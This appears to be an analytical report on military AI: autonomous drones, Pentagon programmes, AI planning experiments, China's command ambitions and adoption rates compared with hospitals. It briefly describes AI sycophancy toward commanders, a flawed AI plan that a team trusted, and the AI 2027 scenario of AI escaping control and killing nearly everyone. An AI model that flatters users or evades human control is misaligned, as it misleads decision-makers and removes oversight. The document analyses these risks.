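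The risk of a mistake also grows with the length of the search, so even a good recognition program can be dangerous if it examines enough objects. To take an invented error rate, suppose a drone misidentifies one harmless vehicle in 1,000 as a target, and that its errors are independent. If it passes 500 harmless vehicles and no real targets, the chance that it will attack one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If the drone guides itself only for the last seconds, the pilot has already chosen one vehicle and excluded the other 499.

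CSIS considers Russia's V2U the drone closest to full autonomy. CSIS has made conflicting statements about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy, which may be because it uses two standards. To meet its standard for "true end-to-end" autonomy, a drone must take a goal from a person, then plan a route, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. A drone could fall short of that and still select and attack a vehicle without a person's approval. There are no reliable public figures for how many V2Us Russia has used or how often they hit their intended targets.

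In 2026 people still pilot or approve most drone strikes. The KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, wrote in March that AI in Ukrainian systems was still mainly human-in-the-loop. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, which means at least 600,000 in three months, so the 10,000 Hornets made up less than 2 percent of the total. Many FPV drones now also have some guidance, but it usually takes over only after a pilot has chosen the target.

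### Swarms

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) defines swarming as cooperative behaviour in which uncrewed systems autonomously coordinate with one another to accomplish a mission, so a large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. If one drone in a swarm crashes, for example, the others would divide up its targets without waiting for an operator.

Most of the mass attacks in Ukraine do not count as swarming by this definition. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every missile. Such drones can overwhelm air defences by arriving together, but planners can arrange that before launch by giving each drone a route and a time. Russia's mesh networks do not prove that its drones swarm either, since drones that relay a pilot's commands may make no decisions of their own.

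There is therefore much less public evidence for swarms in combat than for guidance in the last seconds. Drones in a swarm also need to communicate to coordinate, and an enemy can jam their signals. CSIS notes that American manufacturers each supply control software that works with their own drones, so an army that buys from several companies may have drones that can't share tasks.

### Replicator and its deadline

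Replicator, the American programme to field cheap drones quickly, is a useful test of official timetables because it set a quantity and a deadline. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on August 28, 2023. The Pentagon planned to field "multiple thousands" of uncrewed systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months, at a cost of about $1 billion over two years. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them.

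Troops had received hundreds of drones by the summer of 2025. T.S. Allen had directed the effort at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. He said the unit had delivered "hundreds of drones" and had thousands more on contract when he left, a couple of months before the deadline, and he considered that a success (Aviation Today, 2025). Several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) a similar figure around the deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

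In *Move Fast and Scale*, their 2026 account of Replicator, Hicks and Sherman write that the programme was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, but that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the end of that August. Officials were still describing deliveries in the hundreds when the two-year deadline passed, so the Pentagon almost certainly missed the target.

Late budgets are part of the explanation. Replicator started between budgets, and its planners assumed that Congress would pass the next ones roughly on time. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Defense One (2026) also cites the lack of a permanent institutional home. Hicks and Sherman helped to create the programme, so they have an interest in blaming the budget process, but the delays they describe are on the public record. The delays don't explain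 everything, since the Pentagon still funded the first group of systems and delivered some of them in May 2024.

One forecaster who did well was Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst. He told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timelines except in very limited circumstances. He based this on how the department buys things, while the official forecast relied partly on a judgment that the technology was mature enough. That judgment seems to have been sound, since the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, already existed when the Pentagon selected it.

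Replicator is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than its publicity suggested. Its purchases included the Ghost-X, a surveillance drone, and the Pentagon kept most details of the systems secret, so even an exact delivery count would not show how many could choose their own targets. Ukraine's use of 10,000 Hornets in three months shows that manufacturers can build drones with advanced guidance in large numbers. But Ukraine was buying for a war on its own borders, while Replicator had to supply American forces in the Pacific, where longer distances and bad weather rule out many small drones.

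The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. A second branch of Replicator, for defence against small drones, went to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget request. The other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. DAWG thus relied on uncertain funding even more than Replicator had. An official told Task & Purpose that the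 group would spread out its spending to keep factories working without producing too many drones.

China's swarm programme cannot be checked against a timetable in the same way, because China does not seem to have published how many swarms it plans to deliver or when. The state television broadcast of one operator controlling more than 200 drones is good evidence that Chinese engineers can stage an impressive demonstration. But an American demonstration in 2023 would also have looked encouraging, and would not have revealed that deliveries would fall short.

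### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, which would have sat under an existing headquarters. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that he had put uncrewed systems under a single manager who answered directly to the Pentagon's top leadership. By September 30, he was planning a full Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component.

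A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft. Vincent obtained the memo they issued on November 30, which sets four dates:

- December 4, 2026: guidance goes to the armed forces, and the services receive directions on careers in robotics;
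- December 31, 2026: the team confers with Congress about the command's powers;
- January 7, 2027: the Pentagon sends President Trump its choice of commander;
- October 1, 2027: the command reaches initial operational capability.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", so that the people who use drones also have a say in buying them. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. Congress may be receptive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June, months before Hegseth's speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robotics and autonomous systems command in its draft of the annual defence bill. But Congress has not yet passed that bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress does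 not legislate, the memo says, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

This fallback makes the October 2027 date easier to meet, since the Pentagon could declare a small headquarters with borrowed powers operational. That would be much less than Hegseth announced. Forecasters who want a stricter test could ask whether the command controls its own purchasing budget by that date, or whether units are receiving drones faster than they did under Replicator.

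### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), permits autonomous weapons on certain conditions and sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials review it before development starts and again before troops receive it. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy on autonomous weapons. According to the passages that DefenseScoop (2026) quotes, the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow people to end an attack, and resist enemy manipulation.

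The directive also requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. A commander might meet this requirement by choosing a time and place in which only enemy tanks are likely to appear, without approving each attack.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published or announced the revision that Trump ordered on June 5, though the 90-day deadline passed on September 3. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The 2023 version still applies unless the department has changed it without saying so. Gallego had warned that a hurried revision might shorten testing or weaken human judgment.

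The Senate committee's draft would put the review process into law and add more specific requirements. Weapons would have to allow supervision, let people intervene or stop an attack, send their controllers adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Its operational test office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

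Jamming makes some of these duties hard to carry out, because an operator cannot stop a drone after its link has failed. Developers could make the drone abort whenever it loses contact, but the enemy could then defeat it with a jammer, the problem that led them to add autonomy. A small search area and a short time limit are more practical safeguards. They limit the damage from a mistake, but nobody can correct the mistake once the drone is on its way.

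### What forecasters expect next

According to most forecasts, cheap drones will become more numerous. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said in November 2025 that the US Army would try to buy at least a million within two or three years. Replicator's record is a reason to doubt that timeline. Whether greater numbers will make up for lower quality depends on how the drones fight.

The expectation that autonomous weapons will put fewer soldiers in danger is partly right. In Ukraine, some members of an FPV crew work close enough to the front for enemy drones to reach them, so the Australian Army Research Centre's statement that drones can kill "at no risk to the operator" is too strong there. It is more accurate for aircraft. CSIS points out that when Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. An uncrewed aircraft would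 not have needed a rescue. Autonomy reduces the risk to ground crews only if one team can safely handle several drones, and some commanders may then launch more attacks instead of sending fewer crews.

Autonomous weapons will probably spread to smaller states and armed groups, because much of the technology is commercial. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small drones and many of their parts, and software that works on different models saves a buyer from designing an aircraft. The Houthis in Yemen have already fired drones at ships in the Red Sea, which shows that an armed group can obtain and use attack drones, but not that the drones choose their own targets. Autonomous guidance in the last seconds before impact is likely to spread first, because it solves a problem for any drone pilot facing a jammer and does not require the maps, training data and testing needed to search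 an area reliably.

The limits of batteries and cameras will slow this down. A quadcopter that can fly for 20 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to reach an area 10 kilometres away, which leaves ten minutes to find a target, and a more powerful processor would shorten that time. Ordinary cameras work badly in darkness and fog, and thermal cameras add cost to a drone that its users expect to lose.

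Defenders are adapting too. Smoke, nets and decoys can work against a drone that ignores jamming, and The Strategist reports that Ukraine has built faster interceptors with AI guidance to catch Russian jet-powered drones. Developers will have to keep retraining their recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage, and each new version must then be installed on drones already in storage or at the front. A state with its own programmers and a steady supply of combat video can update its drones every few weeks, but an armed group that bought its guidance modules abroad may have to keep using the old version.

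## AI that plans operations and takes part in command

Even when a drone can find its own target, staff officers decide where to send it, what should fly with it and how the attack serves the wider campaign. So far, AI helps them mainly with documents and target lists. Some strategists expect AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a new instruction for each one, to take over much of this planning. This stage of military AI is still mostly a forecast, but several exercises have compared plans made using AI with plans made by people.

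### What an agent would do in a headquarters

Suppose an army corps has orders to hold a river line. An AI intelligence agent would combine reports from drones, patrols and intercepted calls into an estimate of where the enemy is and what it might do. A planning agent would draft several courses of action, each setting out which units go where, when and with what support. Other software would simulate each draft against a modelled enemy and find, for example, the day the artillery would run out of shells. Once the commander had chosen a plan, agents would write each unit's orders, compare incoming reports with the plan and propose changes.

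Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military strategy and army reservist, argues in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) that a small team could use AI to run several planning groups and spend the time saved on "what if" questions. He also warns that general-purpose models contain more information about pop culture than about war.

Parts of this already exist. Technologists working beside operators at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole network-defence team of AI agents, though this is a design and not yet a working team.

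### Three imagined staffs

In the CSIS report *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) propose rebuilding military headquarters around AI agents. Staffs still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time, with separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply, and have grown slow to coordinate and easy to bomb. Jensen and Strohmeyer sketch three replacements. In a Networked Staff, each section keeps a few officers and gets its own agent. In a Relational Staff, competing groups of agents each write a complete plan, and a senior officer chooses one. In an Adaptive Staff, officers draft a plan with one agent, while other agents keep revising it as supplies and enemy movements change.

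The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers, and had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini repeatedly rate how each staff would cope with three campaigns from Chinese doctrine. The average ratings were:

| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

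According to the report's summary, the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but the appendix ranks the Relational Staff first in the landing scenario. The appendix also lists the Adaptive Staff's overall average as 4.39, while the three figures above average 4.23.

A larger problem is that the ratings came from language models that were given only written descriptions. No agent-based staff planned anything, and the appendix has no ratings for a conventional staff. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model rates one description above another, so the report's statistically significant differences are little evidence of performance in war. Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that the Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the US military. The ratings may help to decide which design to try first, but they are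 not evidence that any of the designs works.

### When people and machines planned against each other

The US Air Force made more direct comparisons in 2025, in three experiments called DASH, using planning tools that software teams had built quickly for the purpose. Officials cited by Breaking Defense said that in the first experiment, people using the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people working alone, with about as many errors.

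The second experiment asked for plans to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as fast per plan. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs expertise to catch them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's, but mentions a case in which only 70 percent of recommendations were valid.

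Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours to check them. In practice, other software would have to narrow them down, and the officer would choose from those that remained.

The third experiment produced the most impressive result. According to the Air Force's account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training,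 such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and replaced the classified data the participants were used to with unclassified approximations. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the whole briefing package for its software.

The comparison also favors the tools, because it sets the best of several against typical human performance. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand. This made the experiment a poor test for the kind of mistake that turned up in the second experiment. Ohlund considered none of the industry tools ready for use. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If all 13 took equally long, making that step instantaneous would save less than 8 percent of the time.

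*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a trial at the US Army's staff college that covered an earlier part of planning called mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require and what it knows about the ground and the enemy. Fourteen students did this mostly by hand, while two others built agents on a Palantir platform. One agent listed tasks, assets and constraints, another assessed the enemy, a third combined their work, and a fourth wrote the briefing. The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours, while the pair took two hours, or four person-hours.

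Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. Equivalence is an imperfect measure of quality, since a better briefing would score lower for being different. The result also comes from a single trial with one team on each side. Even so, the saving in labour is large enough that a stricter test would probably still find some of it. The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments, which they attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions. A commander might overlook a missing risk more easily than a missing map.

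The most widely advertised figure comes from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that supplies AI agents to the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut planning time by 36 percent. *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the figure to independent tests by an unnamed defence research organisation, and reports that the teams using AI did work at least as good as the control groups'. The figure is believable and much smaller than the Air Force's, perhaps because it measures the time whole teams needed rather than the time software took to write a draft. Without a published study, outsiders cannot check how many teams took part or who judged their work.

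AI can also make a team's planning worse. At the US Army War College in July 2025, a team in a Pacific war game asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) recount in *AI Command and Staff* that the plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

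Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent because of how they are designed. Their evidence is an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, in which the AI never mentioned Taiwan. But neither the scenario nor the students mentioned Taiwan, so the exercise is weak evidence of a limit specific to machines. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4o. The anecdote about the flawed plan is more persuasive, because the problem was how people used a bad draft.

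All these results are hard to extend to planning a whole campaign. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues argue in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the British defence ministry's laboratory, that such plans are only "better" or "worse", and that planners find out which only afterwards. So even when a tool scores 97 percent on aircraft routes, no one knows what a comparable score for a campaign would mean.

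### China's "command brain"

The PLA has a similar ambition. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as central to intelligentized war but expect it only in the distant future. Their eventual goal is a "command brain", an AI that would help direct the whole battle. Kania (2025) writes that the PLA regards AI in command decisions as an opportunity to challenge American and NATO dominance. The PLA is trying to buy some of the components for AI-enabled command. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for decision-support and data-fusion software, although a request does not show that anyone delivered a working system.

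The first obstacle is a lack of combat data. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI (2025) describes how the PLA uses war games and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. Simulations can also supply training data for the command brain. But a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of, so a model trained this way may not perform well outside the kind of war the PLA already expects.

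CSET found further worries in 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022. The writers doubted that the PLA had good enough sensors, testing standards or data management, and that its communications would survive heavy fighting. Some feared that unreliable AI would attack friendly troops or start a war. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, CSET also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. That is sensible, but it may mean that some ordinary requests for research money were counted as admissions of failure.

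Officers may distrust an AI system they cannot test, or trust one because it agrees with them. A commander learns little by asking whether a plan is sound if the model tends to tell users what they want to hear. *PLA Daily* called this tendency, known as sycophancy, a "severe threat" to the military, according to the South China Morning Post.

The political obstacle is harder to fix with better engineering. War on the Rocks connects the enthusiasm for AI with Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers, and interprets both as signs that he does not trust his commanders. Nouwens similarly suggests that the leadership might adopt AI command to guard against disloyalty. But an article summarised by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that political pressure distorts the data the AI depends on. If frightened officers all exaggerate how ready their brigades are, the command brain will send brigades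 that cannot fight, and comparing the reports will not reveal the error because they are all wrong in the same direction. Other militaries have poor records too, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

### The argument for a battlefield "singularity"

Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College expects combat to speed up until it reaches a "singularity", at which people can no longer keep up and must give most decisions to machines. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, quotes this prediction and compares it with "hyperwar", a term from the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain. The argument has four steps:

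1. Machines can make military decisions faster than people.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. Each side therefore removes people from its decisions.
4. People then lose control of the pace of the war.

The evidence for the first step is good for narrow decisions. Ship guns have reacted faster than their crews for decades, and the Air Force's tools drafted plans in seconds. Broader questions can take longer. In the British study, two former planners used AI agents to replan the 1943 invasion of Sicily, and one agent took 10 to 15 minutes to work out how different parties would react to an event. That system was an early prototype, and the first step will probably become true of more tasks with newer systems.

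The second step is much weaker, because a quick decision is useful only if forces can act on it. A ship needs twelve and a half days to cross 6,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. If AI cut the planning from three days to one hour, planning and crossing together would still take about four-fifths as long as before.

Logistics and politics can set the pace of a war, however fast commanders decide. In January 1943 Allied leaders chose to invade Sicily, but they did not land until July because they first had to finish the campaign in Tunisia and assemble ships and landing craft. In the late summer of 1944, American armies in France slowed because they had outrun their fuel supplies. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush stopped the ground war against Iraq after 100 hours for political reasons, though his forces could have gone on. Fast targeting did not settle the 2026 war with Iran. Deciding faster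 does win some fights, such as those against incoming missiles or intruders in a network, where the weapons are already in place and seconds matter.

Even there, the third step is not inevitable. An enemy who knows that a system responds without human approval can provoke it with decoys, so removing people has a drawback as well as a benefit. An American general involved in the Air Force experiments expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future", though that view, like the PLA's public insistence on human command, might not last through a losing war.

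People could also lose control without anyone deciding to take it from them. An officer choosing among 6,000 plans depends on the software that ranks them. The number of plans or units to manage may matter as much as speed. Scharre explains that armies are built from squads, platoons and companies because a commander can direct only a few units at once, usually three to five. AI could coordinate thousands of drones individually, but a commander who used it this way would have to delegate the drones' movements to it even when there was plenty of time.

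The last step is only partly right, because the argument describes short fights between machines fairly well but not a campaign that depends on ships, fuel and elected leaders. A commander who cannot follow each exchange of fire can still limit the area, hold back ammunition or order a halt. These controls take hours or days to work, so they would fail if machines did irreparable damage in the first minutes. Scharre thinks that wars beyond human control are unlikely in the near or even the medium term, and that the shift would probably take decades.

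### Forecasts of general AI

Some forecasters expect the decisive change much sooner, because they expect AI to improve itself. The best known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In early 2027, the scenario has a fictional American company build an AI that programs better than any person. The company uses it to speed up research and has superintelligent systems by the end of the year. China steals one of the company's models, and the American and Chinese governments fear that a lead of a few months will decide the balance of military power. In one ending the company slows down and people stay in control, while in the other the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

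AI 2027 is a scenario with specific dates, which readers often mistake for a firm prediction. Its authors' median estimates were already somewhat later than 2027 when they published it. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that moved the full automation of programming to around the early 2030s. That model predates most of the progress AI agents made in 2026, so it may itself be out of date. Their argument also requires faster programming to lead to better AI research, and that research to lead to a military advantage before rivals catch up.

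Specialists in military command have made less dramatic forecasts. Two advocates of "agentic warfare" predicted in *War on the Rocks* that AI agents would act as planners, logisticians and intelligence officers within a few years. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven, wrote three scenarios for American command in 2035 in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*: revolution, regression and evolution. He suspects that people overestimate AI's effect on command in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He expects AI to help with planning sooner than with running operations.

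The opposing view is that armed forces absorb such tools slowly, however good the tools are. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that AI's effect on military power depends on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology. Experiments at the Marine Corps staff college partly support this. The War on the Rocks account of them warns that planning teams designed before generative AI may push it to the margins unless they change how they work. Scharre cites a grimmer precedent, the First World War, when armies took about three and a half years to adapt their tactics to the machine gun. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of the new models.

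This objection is strong against forecasts that depend on thousands of officers changing their habits, but weaker against forecasts of a sudden advantage in hacking or weapons research, where a small group of specialists could use a much better model without reorganising the army. It is also weaker for software that fits into existing work, such as GenAI.mil.

The current abilities of civilian AI support the narrower forecasts best. AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can break into well-protected test networks without help. These skills transfer almost directly to military hacking, network defence and building staff software. They also help with simulations. According to *Media Monitor*, agents can build a war-game scenario in hours, while specialists traditionally need weeks to code one.

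Skill at programming does not show that an AI agent can run a military campaign. A coding agent can test its code and try again within seconds, but a planning agent may not learn for weeks whether it misread the enemy, and it cannot replay the battle. The enemy may also feed it false reports. Running a campaign also takes abilities that programming does not test, such as judging how much exhaustion a battalion can bear or persuading an ally to open its airfields.

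A Marine Corps tournament may soon provide evidence on one of these abilities, planning against an opponent who adapts. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, service members, officials and contractors are due to play online war games against an AI that adjusts its strategy as they play. The games involve drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups. If the AI wins most of them, that will show it can outplay people under the simulator's rules. The organisers could learn more about real command by feeding both sides late and false reports, and by changing the rules halfway through without telling either side.

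## Whether armed forces adopt AI faster than hospitals, and who bears the cost

How fast an institution adopts AI affects how dangerous the AI is, because people who use a system before they understand how it fails will discover the failures in use. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, calls military AI an "abnormal" technology and argues that armed forces are especially prone to adopting it too early. They have an incentive to use AI before their rivals do, even when they don't know how well it works. When it fails, most of the harm falls on other people, and secrecy keeps outsiders from learning how it performs. Secrecy mainly affects whether anyone corrects mistakes, but the claims about rivalry and harm can be checked against what hospitals do.

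### The normal technology thesis

Sullivan is answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They don't deny that AI is important, but they expect its effects to spread gradually even if the models improve fast. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, the first people to use those products, and the later adaptation to them. Suppose researchers develop a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A company still has to build the model into hospital software, hospitals have to buy it, and managers have to make sure a nurse responds to each alert. Inertia, fear of risk, regulation and the expense of fitting new software into existing work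 all slow this down.

They make an exception for armed forces, where they see "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan accepts much of their account of civilian life and tries to explain the exception. He mainly contrasts armed forces with health care, where AI tools are mature but users are cautious. He argues that doctors prefer methods they know, and may be liable if they harm a patient by following AI advice that isn't yet part of standard practice. The risk of liability deters early adopters more than late ones, and once most doctors use a tool, ignoring it could look negligent.

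### An order to hurry

Sullivan's best evidence on rivalry is the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo from Pete Hegseth issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered seven "pace-setting projects" and required each to give a first demonstration within six months and report progress monthly. Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge looks for new tactics, Agent Network develops agents for planning and strikes, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours instead of years, and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The other two are GenAI.mil and a project to build agents for office work.

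Other orders in the memo discourage delay. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange to offer new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. According to Air University, a US Air Force institution, Hegseth said in a speech that the department would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

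Sullivan sees no private-sector parallel, because companies decide separately when to adopt a technology. That is true of whole industries, but individual companies have given their staff similar orders. In 2025, Shopify's chief executive told teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked to hire someone. Hegseth argues that the danger of an enemy moving first justifies accepting more errors, and this reason is more unusual than his methods.

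The memo is better evidence of what Hegseth wants than of how fast the Pentagon moves. FPRI (2026) interprets the projects as an attempt to force adoption across a department without centralised political control, which suggests that adoption would otherwise have been slow. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, a priority project, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The delay shows that security checks can still hold up a project that the department's leaders want quickly, though it is not a strict test of the 30-day rule, because adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model.

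### What the adoption figures show

Figures for both fields exist, but they measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon personnel who have used generative AI | About 80,000 (early 2025) | 1.7 million (September 2026) |
| Maven users | About 50,000 (January 2026) | More than 100,000 (September 2026) |
| US hospitals using predictive AI | 66% (2023) | 71% (2024) |
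| US hospitals using generative AI | Not available | 31.5% (2024) |
| US physicians reporting use or awareness of AI | 38% (2023) | 81% (early 2026) |

The Pentagon figures come from officials whom Harper quotes. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, took the predictive AI figures from annual surveys that each asked more than 2,000 hospitals about models linked to their electronic records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* gives the generative AI figure and also reports that another 24.7 percent of hospitals planned to start within a year. IntuitionLabs, a software company, repeats the American Medical Association's physician figures.

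Growth in AI use at the Pentagon and in hospitals is hard to compare, because the Pentagon counts people and the hospital surveys count institutions. The Pentagon's number of users rose 21-fold in less than two years, while the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose five percentage points in one year. But a hospital counts once whether it uses a model in one ward or in all of them. Physicians are a closer comparison, and their reported rate of AI use is higher, at 81 percent against about 57 percent of Pentagon personnel. This comparison is also rough, because the physician figure may include some who only know about AI, and the Pentagon figure includes people who tried GenAI.mil once. About one in six Pentagon personnel use it nearly every day.

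The Pentagon's own user counts may also be unreliable. Hegseth's memo bases future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, so officials have a reason to count users generously. Graham's figure of more than 2 million users in one week is higher than another official's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. The two officials may have been counting different things.

*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil for reports to Congress. Staff had also used it to create 100,000 agents by April. In September, however, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was still looking at how to fit agents into its work, and that the shortage of computing power scared him. Another official told Harper that commercial data centres could not be used to train models on classified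 data. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis predicts this sort of friction, because it holds that people get access quickly but take longer to reorganise their work.

Comparing similar systems narrows the gap between the two fields further, because hospitals have also taken up office AI quickly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that hospitals' use of AI rose in a year by 25 percentage points for billing and 16 for scheduling. How a hospital buys software seems to matter a lot. Ninety percent of hospitals that used the leading records vendor had predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of the others. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports predictive AI use at 86 percent of hospitals in larger systems and 37 percent of independent ones, and at 81 percent of urban hospitals and 56 percent of rural ones.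 GenAI.mil had a similar advantage, because one office made it available to three million people. Central purchasing may therefore explain its rapid spread as well as rivalry does.

Physical equipment takes longer, at least in the armed forces. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that major American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and the average is rising. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Most of these delays have little to do with AI, but they also delay any AI that has to go into a new aircraft or missile, because the software can't enter service before the weapon does.

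The US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI medical devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025. The list shows that makers can get many products through regulation, but not how many hospitals use them. There is no equivalent public list of military AI systems, so such counts can't show whether armed forces or hospitals adopt AI faster.

Paul Scharre, who has written about how slowly armies adapt, told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt AI more than an arms race in spending. But spending is an imperfect measure, because software that affects thousands of strikes can cost less than one warship.

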